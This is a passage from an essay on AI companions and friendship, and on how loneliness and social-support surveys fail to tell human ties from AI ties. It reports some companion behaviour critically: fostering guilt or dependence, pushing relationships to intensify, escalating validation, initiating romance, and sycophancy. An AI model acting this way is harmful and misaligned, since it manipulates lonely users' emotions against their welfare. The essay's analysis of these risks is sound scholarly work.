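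Klingsheim thinks a different problem would replace them. She imagines that Anya buys an AI called Em for company. Em grows fond of her, and Anya likes Em but wants a new car, so she sells Em to pay for it. The sale seems sinister because Em has the capacities that would make it a possible friend. An AI that could be a friend would in effect be a slave for as long as people bought and sold it, and Klingsheim thinks a slave and an owner can have at best a badly compromised friendship.

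Klingsheim objects to both the inequality and the ownership. Aristotle allowed friendships between unequals, such as parents and children, and a change in the law could end the ownership. Her argument is therefore a reason not to sell such an AI, but it leaves open whether humans could be friends with one that nobody owned.

A loneliness or support survey would not measure whether an AI companion cares about its user. If AI companions began to care about their users tomorrow, a user who noticed no change in her companion's behavior would give the same answers she gave today.

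### What support questionnaires ask about giving

Most support questionnaires cover only what a person gets. The US National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* page reviews three kinds of measure, none of which covers what the person does for others. RAND's *Social Support Survey Instrument*, for example, asks how often kinds of support are "available to you if you need it", such as someone to confide in.

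The Social Provisions Scale is a partial exception. It has 24 statements in six groups, and one group, called nurturance, is about being needed ("There are people who depend on me for help"). A shorter version with 10 statements leaves this group out. Miller, Mesagno and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exercise, Mood, Self-Efficacy, and Social Support as Predictors of Depressive Symptoms* that nurturance reflects support a person provides rather than receives. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to measure support received, but this removes the only statements that could reveal that nobody depends on the respondent. *Health-related quality of life in intensive care survivors* used a 16-statement version that keeps the group.

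The contented man's scores show how much this choice matters. Each statement scores from 1 to 4, where 4 means the most support. Assume that he counts his companion among the "people" who support him, but knows that nobody depends on him:

| Version | Statements on being needed | His score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 statements | 4 | (20 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 84 | 96 |
| 16 statements | 4 | (12 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 52 | 64 |
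| 10 statements | 0 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 40 |

He gets a perfect score on the short version. On the long version he loses 12 points, unless the companion has persuaded him that it depends on him, in which case he could score the full 96. An app that made its users feel guilty about leaving could therefore raise the country's figures for social support.

The scales also fail to detect when a relationship between two people is one-sided. Pia would probably give Ala the highest scores, since he does everything a friend would do. A father who is up every night with a new baby might score low, although he has never mattered so much to anyone. The National Cancer Institute's review reports that partners agree only moderately about how supportive their relationship is, so even a good measure of one person's view captures only part of the relationship.

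Critics of AI companions can therefore claim that a good score on these scales was a fair sign of mutual care before chatbots, but not that the scales measured it. People who support one another usually care about one another too. In the invented country, all 1,000 people can say on the wide reading that they have someone to count on, but at most 500 have a human to turn to. Suppose that 90% of people with a human to turn to have a relationship of mutual care, and that nobody gets it from an AI. Then at most 450 of the 1,000 have mutual care, compared with 900 if everyone had a human to turn to. The calculation assumes that AI companions don't care, so it won't persuade Danaher, but anyone who accepts that assumption should trust the support figure much less as a sign of mutual care.

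Defenders can't use a good support score to show that these relationships are as good as friendships, because Pia's score would be just as good. But they can reasonably ask why a government should investigate whether AI users' ties are mutual when it has never asked that about anyone else's. A fair response would be to ask everyone about the support they give.

Such a question could show whether any human being relies on the user, without settling what AIs are. A man who tells only his companion about his day but drives his neighbour to dialysis every Tuesday would answer it very differently from one whom nobody relies on. The question wouldn't show whether an AI cares about its user or has a good of its own.

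## The objection that the relationship is not authentic, and the case that it is a real good

Pia's friend Ala behaved perfectly but cared only about his own status. Pia got no real care from him, and her friendship also lacked authenticity, meaning that it was not what it appeared to be to her. These problems are separate, because a woman in love with a singer who has never heard of her gets no care from him, but if she knows this, she isn't wrong about the relationship. Someone with an AI companion could be mistaken about the relationship, as Pia was, or understand it, as the singer's fan does.

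### The experience machine

The best-known argument that a life can feel good and still lack something important comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. They could feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and once inside they would believe it was really happening. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after others.

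Nozick thought we would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If we judge life in the machine to be worse although it feels better, then hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, must be false.

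The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a study by Dan Weijers, who also defends friendship with AI, in which 84% of participants refused to enter the machine. But about a third of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Far fewer people choose reality when asked to imagine that they are already in the machine and could leave. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had enjoyed that half more, 55% chose the machine.

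This suggests status quo bias, a tendency to prefer what one already has. The refusals are therefore weaker evidence for the value of reality than they first appear, though the bias doesn't rule that value out.

### Love that is only pretended

Nozick's second case, from 1989, is closer to ordinary relationships. He asked whether we would want our children to have very satisfying lives that depended on deceptions they would never detect. Their friends only pretend to admire their work, their partners have secret affairs, and their own children pretend to love them but detest them. Few of us would call that a wonderful life. Someone living it enjoys feeling loved because he thinks he is loved, and he wants that to be true.

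The case avoids some problems with the machine because the deceived man lives in the real world, makes his own decisions and has a character of his own. But he lacks the love and admiration he believes he has. The philosopher Shelly Kagan made the comparison more exact by describing two businessmen with identical experiences, only one of whom really has his family's love and his colleagues' respect. Most people think he has the better life.

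Hedonists have a good reply to Kagan's version. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, points out that choosing real love sacrifices no happiness, since both lives feel the same. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that only experiences matter, and that real love would add 10 units of value to a life if she is wrong. Real love then has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so she should choose the life that has it even though she is nearly certain that hedonism is true. A fairer test would make the deceived life happier by more than 0.5 units and then ask her which life she would choose.

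Weijers offers such a test with Jenny and Fred, a married couple who love talking about their shared atheism. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the conversations for Jenny's sake, and his new faith makes him a more devoted husband. They die together without her finding out. Weijers compares her with a second Jenny, whose husband never becomes religious and whose marriage is less happy.

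It is at least reasonable to think that the first Jenny had the better life. But Jenny was right that Fred loved her, and wrong only about his religion. The example shows that a happy deception can be worth having, but not that pretended love is as good as real love.

### Whether users are deceived

Critics of AI companionship can raise three objections that are easy to confuse: that users are deceived, that a company's interests shape the companion's warmth, and that imitating friendship is bad in itself.

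A user is in the position of Nozick's deceived man only if she has a false belief about her companion and her happiness depends on it. Many users don't seem to be in that position. The strongly bonded users in Sahandi and Banks's study did not, on average, attribute feelings to the AI. *Love in the time of AI* (Hughes, 2026) describes Lamar, a young British man who plans to spend his life with a chatbot called Julia and lives with the "dissonance" of knowing what she is. He turned to AI after his partner cheated on him with his best friend, a deception by the two people closest to him.

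Vlad's *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* proposes a version of Nozick's machine that fits such users better. People use it in sessions, which they can lengthen, and they remember their actual lives throughout, much as they would during an evening with a companion. Nozick thought that limited doses of the original machine could be quite acceptable, and objected to spending one's whole life in it. His argument therefore hardly applies to the woman who talks with her companion every evening and then goes to work. It is stronger against the contented man whose whole social life is with an AI, but even he knows that he is talking to one.

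Other users may be less clear about it. *Can we be friends with AI?* (Munn and Weijers, 2023) cites a survey in which 131 members of a Replika forum rated how humanlike their companion was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.22. In an interview for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said her companion sometimes brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier, which made her feel that he genuinely cared. A program that stores and retrieves conversations can bring up such details without caring. If she would be heartbroken to learn that her companion felt nothing, her happiness rests partly on a belief that is probably false.

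The best reply to the deception charge is that it applies to particular users, and that giving them honest information could resolve it. A user could ask herself whether she would still value her evenings with the AI if she were certain that it felt nothing. If she would, she is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film.

This reply might weaken as companions become more common. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports Sherry Turkle's prediction that people will gradually stop distinguishing real from simulated relationships, causing a "crisis of authenticity". But a false belief doesn't become true because everyone shares it. Nozick thought a machine that gave everyone the same illusion would be less objectionable than being alone in one, but still objectionable.

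### A company's interest in the companion's warmth

A user may know that her companion is software but not why it tells her that it missed her. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. On this view, the problem is that someone else profits from her attachment and can adjust the companion to strengthen it.

Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that their companions pushed to make the relationship more intense and became better at validating them over time. In one case, the AI seems to have made the first move. It ended an essay by thanking "my human partner", and when the participant asked what it meant, it asked whether the participant would be willing. The romance began there. These accounts can't show that a company planned any of this to make money, since a model could also have learned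 to flirt from romantic fiction.

Defenders can reply that human affection is often mixed with self-interest too. A barman may like his regulars and also want their tips. Munn and Weijers add that emotional dependence is a risk in human friendships as well. Their definition of friendship requires good intentions on both sides, which excludes a con artist who befriends someone to rob them. It would also exclude a companion that worked to keep people paying at the expense of their welfare. The objection is therefore about how a companion is built and sold, and it might not apply to one that ran on the user's own computer and earned nobody any money.

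That seems right, but it doesn't help people who use the products that now exist. The comparison with the barman is also misleading because of scale. He can charm a few dozen people, while a company could change the behaviour of millions of companions in one update, or shut them all down. Weijers and Munn accept that this power gives companies special duties, and suggest that companies might have to warn or compensate users before ending a service, because closing it could in effect kill some people's friends.

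### Whether imitating friendship is bad in itself

A user could understand exactly what her companion is, and a charity could run it with no interest in her money. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that something could still be wrong. Her argument has four steps:

1. The capacity for friendship is one of the most valuable human capacities, like the capacity for knowledge or control over one's own body.
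2. It is bad in itself for a person when something blocks her from using such a capacity.
3. Someone who tries to be friends with a language model is using this capacity and can't succeed.
4. So the relationship is bad for her in this respect, whatever else it does.

Helton compares it to blocking someone's way along the pavement. The person can still walk elsewhere, but the obstruction is bad even if it has no further consequences. She also compares the user to someone who turns to pseudoscience for knowledge and fails to learn about the world, however much he enjoys it.

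The argument covers only what Helton calls pseudo-friendships, in which the user tries to give and receive care. It doesn't cover a shy person practising conversation or an actor rehearsing a scene. A user who knows that the AI doesn't care can still be in a pseudo-friendship, because she may experience the relationship as mutual, much as a straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Helton also accepts that the benefits can outweigh the harm, for example when a companion relieves an isolated person's painful loneliness.

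The philosopher Luke Roelofs replied in the comments that blocking a capacity isn't always bad. A comedian who ties his legs together for a joke can't walk, but nothing has gone wrong, because he is doing what he set out to do. A user who wants the comfort of a friendly conversation, and knows that this is all she will get, also achieves her aim. Roelofs suspects the real danger is that people's friendship skills will atrophy. Lott and Hasselberger have a similar worry about tools that stand in for friends.

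Roelofs's reply seems strong for users who want comfort, but weaker for someone like Lamar, who appears to want a partner. Helton's argument may describe him well, but it doesn't establish how bad the failure is. People also fail when they try to befriend a neighbour who turns out not to like them, and we feel sorry for them without thinking that their lives have gone badly. If the real danger is a loss of skill, experiments are needed to test for it, and the trials lasted only a few weeks.

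### What an AI companion can give

The positive case starts from benefits that don't depend on what the companion is. If a conversation calms a man who is panicking at three in the morning, he really is calmer. Munn and Weijers (2025), in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, give the experience of emotional support as one way these friendships can be good, and think the friendships can also benefit wider society. In their 2023 paper, they argue that a friendship needn't be authentic, and that inauthenticity matters only if it leads to bad interactions or bad intentions.

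Practice is another such benefit. Munn and Weijers suggest that people who are shy, socially anxious or hurt by past friendships could use a chatbot to build the confidence to try again with people. They cite early work on a chatbot for survivors of sexual violence, who may find it less intimidating to tell a chatbot what happened than to tell another person. The skills are real if they carry over to conversations with people, which Munn and Weijers present mainly as a possibility. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which mostly covers dangers, lists better relationships with other people among the possible benefits.

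A companion can also help someone understand herself. She may realise that she is angry with her brother only when she tries to explain why she hasn't called him. Writing in a diary can do this too, but a companion can also ask follow-up questions. The benefit depends on how honest the companion is, because one that always agrees with her could leave her more certain and less accurate about herself.

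Shared activity is a harder case. Lott and Hasselberger count doing things together as a core part of friendship. A user and her AI can produce a real detective story, but whether they shared the activity or she used a very good tool depends on what the AI is, which is disputed. Being heard is similar. Perhaps a user has been heard only if someone was listening, though she can certainly feel heard and gains something by putting a worry into words.

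The case is strongest for people with few alternatives. Munn and Weijers imagine someone who can't leave home. She can make friends online, but she may eventually have to explain why she can never visit them, an awkward conversation she wouldn't need to have with an AI. Munn and Weijers also mention a Replika user who was married and had several human friends, but considered the AI her best friend. She seems to have added a relationship without giving up the others.

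Their evidence that users find the interactions rewarding is less convincing. They point out that some people have paid for a premium version of the same chatbot for years, but people also pay for years to gamble.

### What human friendship adds

Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, accepts many of these benefits. According to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, a review of her 2026 book *Artificially Yours*, she sets out to be "curious rather than judgmental" about people who call a chatbot a friend. In her view, friendship gives us pleasure, helps us work out who we are and become better people, and is worth having for its own sake. She thinks chatbots can provide some of the pleasure and help.

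Tiberius is also less strict than Aristotle about usefulness. If you ask a friend to help you move house, you are using him, but she thinks that is part of what makes friendship valuable. So in her view, being useful doesn't by itself disqualify an AI companion as a friend.

Tiberius thinks human friends offer their own perspective and what she calls friction, as well as mutual care. A friend has seen things you haven't, and knowing him means trying to see the world as he does. Friction arises when he wants to watch a different film, turns up late or takes offence at a joke. Putting up with this makes people more tolerant and compassionate. Even if an AI companion argued and sulked, its user could probably switch that setting off.

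Tiberius also distinguishes "between being loved and feeling loved", and loneliness scales mostly record the feeling. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she says that a world in which chatbots replaced human relationships would be a dystopia, "no matter how fun the chatbots are". The invented country is approaching that world, since 500 of its 1,000 people have no human to turn to.

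Charles Barbour, who wrote the Open Forum review, finds her picture of friendship too rosy because choosing one person as a friend means passing over others. Some of the 500 may have been passed over themselves. For them, the realistic alternative to an AI companion might be no companion at all, so a comparison with ideal friendship would be irrelevant.

### How three theories of well-being judge the population

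Whether the 500 are doing well depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts the answers into three kinds of theory and then suggests combining them. In the invented country, only 20 of the 500 are often lonely. The table shows what a supporter of each view could say about the social lives of the other 480, assuming their companions don't care about them.

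| View | What makes a life go well | Are the 480 doing well socially? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experiences | Yes, if they feel as good as their answers suggest |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants in one's own life | Yes for those who want good company, no for those who want real love |
| Objective list | Certain goods, whether or not one wants them | Only in part, if mutual love or friendship is on the list |
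| Combined view | Having those goods and also wanting them | No, if contentment without mutual love has little value |

Hedonists come closest to accepting a good loneliness score at face value. Even they would want to know more, because a person who isn't lonely can still be bored or miserable for other reasons.

On the version of desire theory that Parfit calls the Success Theory, a person's well-being depends on whether her desires about her own life are actually fulfilled. If she wants not to be deceived, deception is bad for her even if she never finds out. Suppose that 180 of the 480 want someone who truly cares about them and wrongly believe that their companion does, while the other 300 only want good company. Both groups could give identical survey answers, but the theory implies that only the 300 have what they want. Taking the survey at face value would therefore be right for 62.5%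 of the 480.

Adding up satisfied desires can also mislead. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can always have. You would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet your life would be no better. Parfit concludes that a desire theorist should count only preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. An AI companion that made a man crave a conversation every night and then supplied it could be like the drug. Whether he is glad to live with this habit is therefore a better guide to his well-being than how often he opens the app or how long he has paid for it.

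Parfit's examples of bad things on an objective list include being deceived and being manipulated, so the deception and commercial objections would both matter even if the user didn't mind. But besides friendship, a list can include pleasure and self-knowledge, which a companion might provide. A supporter of this theory could say that the 480 have some of what makes a social life good but lack another important part.

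Parfit's combined view is the least favourable to the survey. On this view, a good life might require both real goods, such as mutual love, and a strong desire for them, and either might be worth little without the other. This is awkward for critics too, because if the contented man has no wish for human friends, sending him to a weekly lunch club wouldn't do him much good unless he came to like it.

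### Wants that shrink to fit what is available

A well-known weakness of desire theory is that people can come to want less because they can't get more. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor measure of how they are doing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women who accept unequal treatment because they have never known anything else.

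The contented man could be like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Perhaps he tried for years to make friends, failed, found an AI companion and decided that he had never much liked people. But losing a desire isn't always a bad sign. Someone might lose interest in football after discovering chess, for example. Elster distinguished the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately changing what one wants. It also matters whether the man could have had friends if he had wanted them.

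If most people were bonded to AI, fewer people could find human company when they wanted it. Suppose a woman would like to go out on Fridays, but her neighbours all prefer to stay in with their companions. She gets one too, and after a year she no longer misses going out. Nobody deceived or forced her, and her neighbours each did what they liked. But she wants less because other people's choices left her with fewer options, and the country's loneliness figures would show only that she is content.

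Parfit suggests judging such cases without a list of goods, by considering both the preferences a person has now and those she would have had in the other lives open to her. In his example, he could go to a party or stay home and read *King Lear*, and he wouldn't regret either choice. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed home, staying home gives him the better evening.

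The loneliness gap can't capture this difference. Suppose the contented man wants relationships worth 4 and has relationships worth 4, while in another possible life he has close human friends, wants relationships worth 8 and has them. Then:

- **With the AI companion:** L = 4 − 4 = 0.
- **With human friends:** L = 8 − 8 = 0.

He isn't lonely in either life. But if he would be mildly glad of life with the AI and very glad of life with friends, Parfit's test implies that life with friends would be better for him, even though he would never regret the life he has. The test could also favour the AI. A man who finds other people exhausting might be very glad of his companion and only mildly glad of a busy social life.

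### Whether it is paternalistic to doubt contented people

If someone says that she is happy with her AI companion, it can seem arrogant to reply that her social life is lacking. The sociologist Elyakim Kislev, quoted in The Nation's *Love in the Time of Chatbots*, thinks that "being judgmental is out of the question" as long as technology meets people's emotional needs. Prvulovich discusses Hendrik Kempt's related argument that philosophical disputes about the meaning of friendship hardly matter to people who already see an AI as their friend.

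Prvulovich answers that one party's experience can't settle what a relationship is, because that party may be mistaken, as Othello was when he thought Iago was his friend. This is a good answer to a user who believes her companion loves her, but it has much less force against one who says she knows it doesn't and likes her life anyway. She has made no mistake about the AI, and she is the best authority on how she feels and what she wants.

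Someone can also doubt that a life is going as well as it could without wanting to interfere with it. Helton thinks pseudo-friendships are bad in one respect but never suggests that anyone should take them away. Governments could act on such doubts without overriding anyone's choices by following Nussbaum, who argued that they should make sure people have real opportunities for certain goods, including close ties with others, and let them decide whether to take them. A government could then worry about the woman whose neighbours all stay in, and leave alone a man who has plenty of invitations but prefers his AI companion.

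If people tend to favour the life they already have, as research on the experience machine suggests, a contented user's statement that she wouldn't swap her companion for human friends is weak evidence that she is better off. A happily married critic with many friends saying that he would hate to live as she does is equally weak evidence that she is worse off. People who have had both close human friends and an AI companion are better placed to compare them, though someone like Lamar may be judging all human relationships by one very bad one.

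## How the measures could separate human and AI ties

People who disagree about whether the contented man is missing something could still agree that a survey should record that his support comes from an AI. The usual questions about support don't identify its source. Researchers have started to measure ties to AI separately, though mostly among people who already use chatbots.

### Borrowed measures

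Banks and Li (2025), in *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, reviewed research on close relationships with robots, voice assistants and chatbots. They searched in late 2024 and kept 71 of the 5,708 works they found. Only 31 of these defined companionship or something close to it, such as friendship or attachment. The 24 studies that used questionnaires measured more than 50 different things. The most common was intimacy, which only seven studies measured. Five measured attachment, one of them by adapting the idea of brand attachment. Two studies that both report "attachment" to a companion may therefore have measured quite different things.

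Researchers had adapted 28 of the measures from work on human relationships, often without checking that they suited machines. Banks and Li worry that this makes a relationship with a machine look like a poor copy of a human one from the start, and they suggest that measures designed for machines, or hybrid measures, might work better. That may be right for research on AI companions, but a government needs to compare human and AI ties, and it can ask everyone the same adapted question about both. A scale made for machines may describe AI ties better, but it provides no comparable figure for human ties.

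### A scale for companionship with a machine

Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, built a scale of this kind. It starts from the review's definition of machine companionship, a coordinated connection that lasts over time, feels positive and is worth having for its own sake. Banks and a colleague wrote 54 statements, and after four experts had commented, Banks cut them to 44. Each completes a sentence that begins "My connection with", followed by the AI's name. The 467 adults who rated them from 1 to 7 are the people whom Sahandi and Banks later sorted into five groups. Banks kept only statements that clearly belonged to one cluster of answers, which left 12 in two parts:

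| Part | Statements | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eudaimonic exchange (what the person gains) | 7 | "makes me better"; "is fulfilling"; "is collaborative" | 5.32 |
| Connective coordination (a sense of being together) | 5 | "involves mutual care"; "is a strong bond" | 4.25 |

The second part is closer to ordinary companionship. People who described the AI as a friend, partner or sibling averaged 4.90 on this part, compared with 3.18 for people who described the AI as an assistant or colleague. People who scored high on the first part tended to use the AI because it was effective and helpful, so a novelist who values a chatbot purely as an editor could score high on that part.

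Banks then tried the 12 statements on a new sample of 249 people. A two-part scale fitted the answers better than a one-part scale, but the fit was mixed. It scored .098 on one common index of misfit, where researchers usually want a value below about .08. Neither part had a stable link with loneliness. Together they explained less than 2% of the variation in loneliness in the first sample, and there was no link in the second. This is a good reason to measure both loneliness and the strength of someone's tie to an AI, since loneliness scores are evidently a poor guide to the strength of that tie.

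A user who gives "involves mutual care" a high rating feels that the care is mutual, but Helton would say they are mistaken. The scale is also poor at detecting bad relationships. Because it defines companionship as positive, a user who is miserable but can't stop using the companion could get the same low score as one who is barely interested. Banks also dropped all the reverse-scored statements, reasonably, because feeling alone isn't the exact opposite of being together. As a result, anyone who ticks "agree" for every statement appears devoted to their companion.

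Most of the statements would make sense with a brother's name in place of the AI's. But Banks tested them only with AI users, so we don't yet know whether a score of 5 for a brother would mean the same as a 5 for a chatbot.

### Counting chatbot confidants

Zhang and colleagues took a simpler approach in the first Stanford survey of Character.AI users. Like the Lubben scale, it asked 1,131 people how many relatives, and how many friends, they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. It then asked the same about chatbots. Answers ran from 1 ("none") through 2 ("one") and 3 ("two") to 6 (about nine or more).

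The average for chatbots was 2.89. The two human questions added up to 5.73, or about 2.87 each, so these users had roughly as many chatbots to confide in as friends or relatives. The survey accepted only people who had talked with at least three chatbots, which must have raised the chatbot average. The result is still striking, but Zhang and colleagues don't highlight it. They counted only the human answers as social support and made the chatbot answer part of their intensity scale.

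Measuring human ties separately from chatbot use allowed a test that a combined count would have ruled out. People with more human confidants tended to have higher well-being, but this link was weaker among more intense chatbot users. The coefficient was 0.51 at average intensity of chatbot use and 0.40 at one standard deviation above average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human ties. But the results also fit the idea that chatbots make up for some missing friends, because the link between intensity and well-being was stronger among people with few human ties (0.36, at one standard deviation below average) than among people with many (0.14). Both interpretations fit the same statistics, so these results can't show which is right.

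### Four changes to general surveys

Most people don't have an AI companion, so a national survey needs questions that suit everyone and take little time. These are drafts that nobody has tested:

| Change | Draft question |
|---|---|
| Say whether AI counts | "In this section, 'people' and 'friends' mean human beings only. How many friends could you call on for help?" |
| Ask about humans and AI separately | "When something worries you, how often can you talk it over with (a) another person, (b) an AI, such as a chatbot?" |
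| Ask about support given | "In the past four weeks, how often has another person relied on you for help or comfort?" |
| Record how people spend their time | "Between 7 and 8 yesterday evening, who were you with or talking to: nobody, a person in the room, a person by phone or online, or an AI?" |

**Saying whether AI counts** takes only one added sentence. It would stop a country's figures from improving just because more people had started to call their AI a friend. But the answers would give no information about AI ties, so the contented man would look the same as a man with nobody to talk to. Some respondents will also forget the instruction, or ignore it because they find it insulting. The instruction also works only for questions about who is in a person's life. If a woman's AI keeps her from feeling isolated, telling her to leave it out when she rates that feeling means asking how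 she would feel without it.

Any new wording also breaks the comparison with earlier years. Zhang and colleagues first asked people for their main reason for using chatbots, then asked them to rate each reason in the one-year follow-up. The new question was better, but it made the two surveys hard to compare. To preserve the comparison, a statistics office could ask half its sample the old question for a year or two.

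Asking each question twice, once about people and once about AI, reveals the most, and such questions are easy enough to write. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 228 Americans describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then randomly assigned them to rate how important four kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI chatbot. This design compares groups, but a national survey would have to ask each person about both sources to find out who relies on which.

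Wang-Sun and colleagues asked everyone about support from AI and support in real life, but with different questionnaires. Their 26 statements about AI support, covering emotional support, companionship, information and practical help, came from a scale for online support between people, while the questions about real life came from another scale. The researchers can therefore rank people on each kind of support but can't show that someone gets more comfort from an AI than from friends. Using the same wording for both would fix this.

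Asking about human and AI ties separately would turn ten support questions into twenty. A filter question could limit the second set to people who had recently used AI for company or advice. If 10% qualified, which is the share of US adults who told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, the average respondent would answer 1 + (0.10 × 10) = 2 extra questions. Some users will hide an AI companion from an interviewer, so the AI figures would probably be too low.

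Asking people directly what AI has done to their social lives gives better evidence of what they think about AI than of its effect on them. To answer accurately, they would have to know how connected they would have felt without chatbots, and someone who has drifted away from her friends over three years may not know why. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) reports on a survey that asked 504 US adults this question. About 16% said chatbots had made their sense of social connection worse, 10% said better, 48% saw no change, and the rest had never used one.

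**Support given** matters partly because a woman who turns to an AI may do less for her relatives and friends without feeling any loss. A question about the support she gives could detect this change without surveying her relatives or friends. However, people tend to overstate how much support they give, and a low answer can reflect illness rather than isolation. Giving more is also not always better, since someone who nurses her mother day and night would get the top score while close to collapse.

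**Time diaries** would show whether an hour with an AI replaces a phone call or an hour of television. They also depend less on memory than estimates of average use do. The Stanford follow-up asked people to estimate their average daily time with chatbots and, on the same six-point scale, with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that memory can distort such answers and recommend prompting people during the day or logging their use automatically.

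Records of this kind are expensive, and many people refuse to share them. In the first Stanford survey, participants earned $4 for the questionnaire and could earn another $20 by sharing their chat histories, but only 237 of the 1,131 shared them, and they tended to be heavier users. About 93% of those who shared had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship, although few people in the full sample had called companionship their main reason for using chatbots. Some of those conversations were role-play, which software can easily misclassify as a relationship.

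Researchers could instead ask someone who knows the respondent how often the respondent sees other people. This wouldn't work for a respondent with no human ties, but being unable to name anyone to ask is itself important evidence of isolation.

### Two people with the same total

Suppose a survey asks how often four kinds of support are available: someone to confide in, comfort, advice and enjoyable company. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "always", so the maximum total is 12. Ruth always has all four kinds of support, entirely from people, and Maya has the same support entirely from an AI.

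| Form of the questions | Ruth | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| One question for each kind, wide reading | 12 | 12 |
| One question for each kind, narrow reading | 12 | 0 |
| Separate questions | 12 from people, 0 from AI | 0 from people, 12 from AI |

Single questions either hide the difference between the two women or leave out all of Maya's support. Separate questions about people and AI would show both. They would also distinguish Ruth from a third person, Tom, who gets 12 points for support from people and 12 for support from an AI. On the single questions, Tom would score 12, the same as Ruth, because he can answer "always" only once per question.

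These scores don't settle who has the better life, because they would be the same in very different circumstances. Ruth's support might all come from a husband who reads her messages and won't let her see her sister, while Maya has left a marriage like that and is glad to have a listener without having to give anything in return. Or Ruth might have three old friends, and Maya might long for one. Someone who thinks mutual care is essential can point to Maya's 0, while those who think only feelings matter can ignore the split and look at how happy each woman is.

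### What an AI tie should count for in an index

The trouble starts when somebody has to turn the two figures into one, as the designers of an index like WHO's might. Let w be the value of an AI tie compared with a human one. In the invented country, 50% of people have a human to turn to and the other 50% have only an AI, so its score is:

50% + (w × 50%)

A country where 80% of people have a human to turn to and the rest have nobody would score 80% whatever the value of w. The invented country would score 50% if w is 0 and 100% if w is 1, and the two would tie if w is 0.6. Which country ranks as better connected therefore depends on w, which no respondent supplied.

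Leaving AI ties out of the index sets w, their weight relative to human ties, at 0, which is not a neutral choice. If a company shut down every companion and half the country lost its only confidant, the index wouldn't change. Counting both kinds of tie equally sets w at 1, and a government could then replace its day centres with chatbots and report no loss. Reporting separate figures avoids both assumptions, because w is needed only when someone adds the figures together. Separate figures still aren't perfectly neutral, since a minister has to choose which one to publicise.

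Studies could help estimate w for specific outcomes. If long studies found that a human confidant lowered the risk of depression by 10 percentage points and an AI confidant by 4, then w would be 0.4 for predicting depression. It would be close to 0 for getting a lift home from hospital. It would also vary between people, since an AI presumably adds more to the life of a housebound widow than to Tom's. No study could determine w for an index of flourishing, because a hedonist and someone who considers mutual love good in itself would disagree about it even with the same data.

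If there has to be a single headline figure, counting only human ties seems the safer choice, provided that the index's name makes this clear and the AI figure appears next to it. If the index leaves out AI companions that make people less lonely, the loneliness rate still captures that benefit. But if it counts an AI as someone to turn to, it could hide how many people have nobody who could come round in an emergency, and the loneliness rate may not reveal the problem either.
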